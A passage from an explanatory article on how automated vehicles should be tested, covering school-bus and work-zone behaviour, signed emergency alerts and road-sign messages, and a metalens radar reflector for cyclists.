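Four outfits, three light levels and two headlamp settings make 24 conditions, so testing each one thoroughly, with 59 runs, would take 1,416 runs per car. Kidd and Spivey made 167 runs for three cars. It would be more practical to make a few runs in every condition, then many more wherever a car fails or a failure would be especially dangerous. The follow-up runs are essential because 24 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would produce about one false alarm by chance alone.

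Carmakers can run far more tests in simulation, but those tests are useful only if the simulation reproduces the fault. A simulated lidar that measures every distance perfectly will never show blooming. The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and that conditions stay the same. Fifty-nine runs without a failure, all with one brand of vest on one dry track, show very little about other vests or rain.

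### Testing what the car does next

A robotaxi can recognise a school bus, stop correctly, and then drive off while children are still crossing. Tests therefore have to continue after the robotaxi stops, until the bus's signals end. The simplest measure is whether the robotaxi moves before then.

Testers should add the pressures that lead to bad decisions. Other cars could overtake the stopped bus, as they did in Austin, or the wait could be unusually long. A remote assistant could deliberately give a wrong answer to test whether anything else in the system catches it. In a work zone, testers could put an obstacle on the open side of a row of cones, so that the car must either slow down or swerve into the closed lane.

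NHTSA plans to ask for public comment on how to assess automated driving systems. It eventually aims to define skills that the systems must demonstrate in objective, repeatable tests. Staying stopped for a school bus would be an obvious candidate, because the correct behaviour is clear and easy to measure.

A software update makes earlier results less reliable, because the 59 clean runs tested the previous version. Waymo's August 2025 release gave an older feature a dangerous new effect, and incidents continued after the company's fix. Developers therefore need to repeat all the tests after an update, including tests of behaviour they did not mean to change.

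Replaying recorded scenes is a quick way to check whether new software still detects a signal. It works less well for checking the car's decisions, because a recording can't respond to what the car does. If the new version starts moving two seconds earlier, the recording still shows the view from where the old version was waiting. Developers need an interactive simulation or a test track to check those decisions.

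By the same formula, a company would need about 3,000 encounters in a row without a violation to support a claim that its cars illegally pass fewer than one stopped school bus in 1,000. Readers can't check Waymo's report of no citations since March against this figure without a count of encounters.

Incident reports should include that count and cover failures that hurt nobody, since most of the known school-bus and construction-zone incidents ended without a collision. To find the fault, investigators need the software version, the sensor recordings, what the software detected, and any advice from a remote assistant. Reports from bystanders aren't enough, as the unreported violations in Austin showed.

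### Road markings and work zones

Road agencies can make some signals easier for machines to read with little downside for people. Besides its suggestions about cones and LED signals, Part 5 of the 11th edition of the MUTCD, the US traffic-control manual, recommends that agencies consider lines at least 6 inches (15 cm) wide on freeways and continuous markings where a work zone begins. A 6-inch line takes 50% more paint than a 4-inch one, but agencies repaint their lines regularly anyway, and wider lines probably help tired or older drivers too.

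Better markings would help less if Waymo's cars entered the closures because the software gave closures too little priority. Crews could also publish the location of each closure digitally so that cars can plan around it, but someone would have to update the record whenever the crew moves the cones. A car that relies on a wrong record over its own sensors could drive into the works.

Dehman and Farooq (2021), in *Are Work Zones and Connected Automated Vehicles Ready for a Harmonious Coexistence?*, searched a database of more than 1.25 million transport records and found only 12 on connected and automated vehicles at work zones. Their review describes many ways connected cars could improve traffic there, but several depend on how many vehicles have the equipment. According to studies they cite, a dedicated lane makes sense only when at least 20% of vehicles are connected and automated. One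 merging strategy requires every vehicle to be connected and automated.

### Alerts from emergency vehicles and signs that prove their origin

A fire engine could send its position to nearby cars whenever its lights are on. Cars would receive the alert around bends and through smoke, and lens flare wouldn't affect it. The alert could also reach a car long before its camera could detect the engine.

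The main limitation is coverage. An alert helps only if the emergency vehicle sends it and the approaching car can receive it, so if the two are independent,

share of encounters covered = share of emergency vehicles that send × share of cars that receive.

If half of emergency vehicles and 30% of cars had the equipment, alerts would cover 15% of encounters. Both sides also have to pay before either gets much benefit, which slows early adoption.

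Message delays matter at high speed. Dehman and Farooq cite an estimate that a message passed from car to car takes 0.4 to 0.8 seconds to reach the fourth following vehicle, while a message sent to the whole group takes about 0.1 seconds. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 24 m in 0.8 seconds and 3 m in 0.1 seconds. Position errors are harder to deal with because they can make a fire engine on a bridge appear to be on the road below. A car could reasonably respond to an alert by slowing down and lowering its detection threshold for parked vehicles, but it shouldn't brake hard for an alert alone.

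Anyone who could fake an alert could slow traffic, so cars need a way to verify the sender, usually a digital signature. The fire department's equipment signs each message with a secret key, and the car checks the signature with a matching public key that an authority has certified. If someone alters the message, the check fails. The message also has to include its time and place, or an attacker could record a genuine alert and replay it later or somewhere else.

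Road signs could transmit digitally signed messages in the same way. A stop sign's message might include the sign's exact position and the direction it faces, so a car could reject a copy on another street. This would protect against many false signs and against stickers, since the car wouldn't depend on the sign's appearance. It would not help if someone removed the sign together with its transmitter.

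A digital signature proves who sent a message but not that the message is true. Suppose a road crew covers a speed-limit sign with a temporary limit and forgets to update the digital version. Human drivers would follow the temporary limit while machines followed the old one, and nothing would warn either group of the mismatch. A printed sign at least gives everyone the same information.

### A bicycle reflector for radar

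Ordinary reflective strips hardly affect a radar echo, so a cyclist who wants a stronger echo needs a different device. *A Metalens-based Bicycle Safety Reflector for Autonomous Vehicle Radars* (Ghasemi, Hester and Eid, 2026) describes a reflector that is 53 mm square and 20 mm deep, weighs 0.61 g and needs no battery.

The reflector has two layers. The front layer is a thin circuit board with a pattern of metal rings that delay the radar wave by different amounts across the surface. These delays focus the wave like a lens, onto a spot that depends on the direction the wave came from. Small antennas on the back layer pick up the wave at that spot and send it back through the lens, which directs it towards the radar. On its own, the reflector gave a strong echo up to 40 degrees to either side.

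In an outdoor test, a car radar on a tripod detected the reflector at 71 m, with a signal just above the level that engineers usually require for reliable detection. The team then put it on the back of a bicycle 20 m away and compared the echo with that of the bicycle alone. Because a radar wave spreads out on the way there and again on the way back, the echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so

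increase in detection range = (increase in echo strength)^(1/4).

| Angle of bicycle to radar | Echo, compared with no reflector | Estimated detection range |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 110 times stronger | 3.2 times longer |
| 5° | 25 times stronger | 2.3 times longer |
| 10° | 8 times stronger | 1.7 times longer |
| 15° | 4 times stronger | 1.4 times longer |

The advantage shrinks quickly with angle, but even a 40% longer range could give a car useful extra time. The team estimated the ranges from the echoes and did not measure them on the bicycle. The radar was also stationary, so the obvious next test is with a moving car. A rider's body would add its own echo, so the improvement may be smaller for a real cyclist. A rear reflector would also not help a cyclist crossing the road, who is side-on to the car.

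A stronger echo doesn't identify the object either. Ghasemi and colleagues cite the 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. They note that the car had detected her, but its software failed to classify her as a pedestrian or a bicycle until it was too late. A stronger echo alone might not have prevented this recognition failure. The team plans to add a distinctive signal to the reflector, which could help with recognition, but a car that relied on this signal would also slow for a reflector on a letterbox.

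Ghasemi and colleagues call the reflector low-cost but give no price. They also cite work from 2013 on flexible radar reflectors for road workers' jackets, so one jacket could in principle make a worker visible to both drivers and radar.

### Who should adapt

Kidd and Spivey blame inadequate hardware or brittle software for the failures they found, and AAA also wants carmakers to improve their systems. On this view, machines must cope with the conventions people already use, because pedestrians can't buy new gear for every new sensor. Otherwise, a cyclist might need a reflective strip for human drivers, a radar reflector for one car and something else for the next. The radar reflector works at the frequencies car radars use today, so every cyclist would need a new one if carmakers changed those frequencies.

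Special equipment also leaves out children, visitors and anyone who can't afford it or forgets it, and they could end up worse off. If most cyclists in a detector's training data had reflectors, the detector could learn to rely on the reflectors, just as medical classifiers learned to rely on ink and rulers. After a crash, an insurer might also argue that a cyclist without a reflector had been careless.

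Others argue that shared signals should serve both people and machines, just as earlier signals were adapted for new users. Many pedestrian crossings now have sounds for people who can't see the lights, and the recommended brightness of US road signs allows for older drivers' eyesight. Both signals still work for everyone else, and nobody has to carry special equipment.

This comparison is imperfect because carmakers can install better cameras and retrain their software, whereas a blind pedestrian can't choose to see a traffic light. Carmakers also sell the product that creates the new need, so it seems fair for them to bear most of the cost. They can often act faster too. Waymo updated its whole fleet in under two weeks, while replacing every vest and sign would take years.

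The case for changing the signal is much stronger when software can't solve the problem. For example, a camera can record an LED lamp as dark, and agencies could install faster-pulsing lamps as old ones wear out. Wider lines are similarly easy to justify. A device that every cyclist has to buy is much harder to justify, even if it works well.

Aids such as alerts, signed messages and radar reflectors are safest as an extra margin. A car should have to pass its tests without them, and testers can then measure how much each one adds. Testing with and without them would also show whether a car is becoming more dependent on them. If a software update improves a car's results with radar reflectors but worsens its results without them, the update has made the road more dangerous for cyclists who don't have one.
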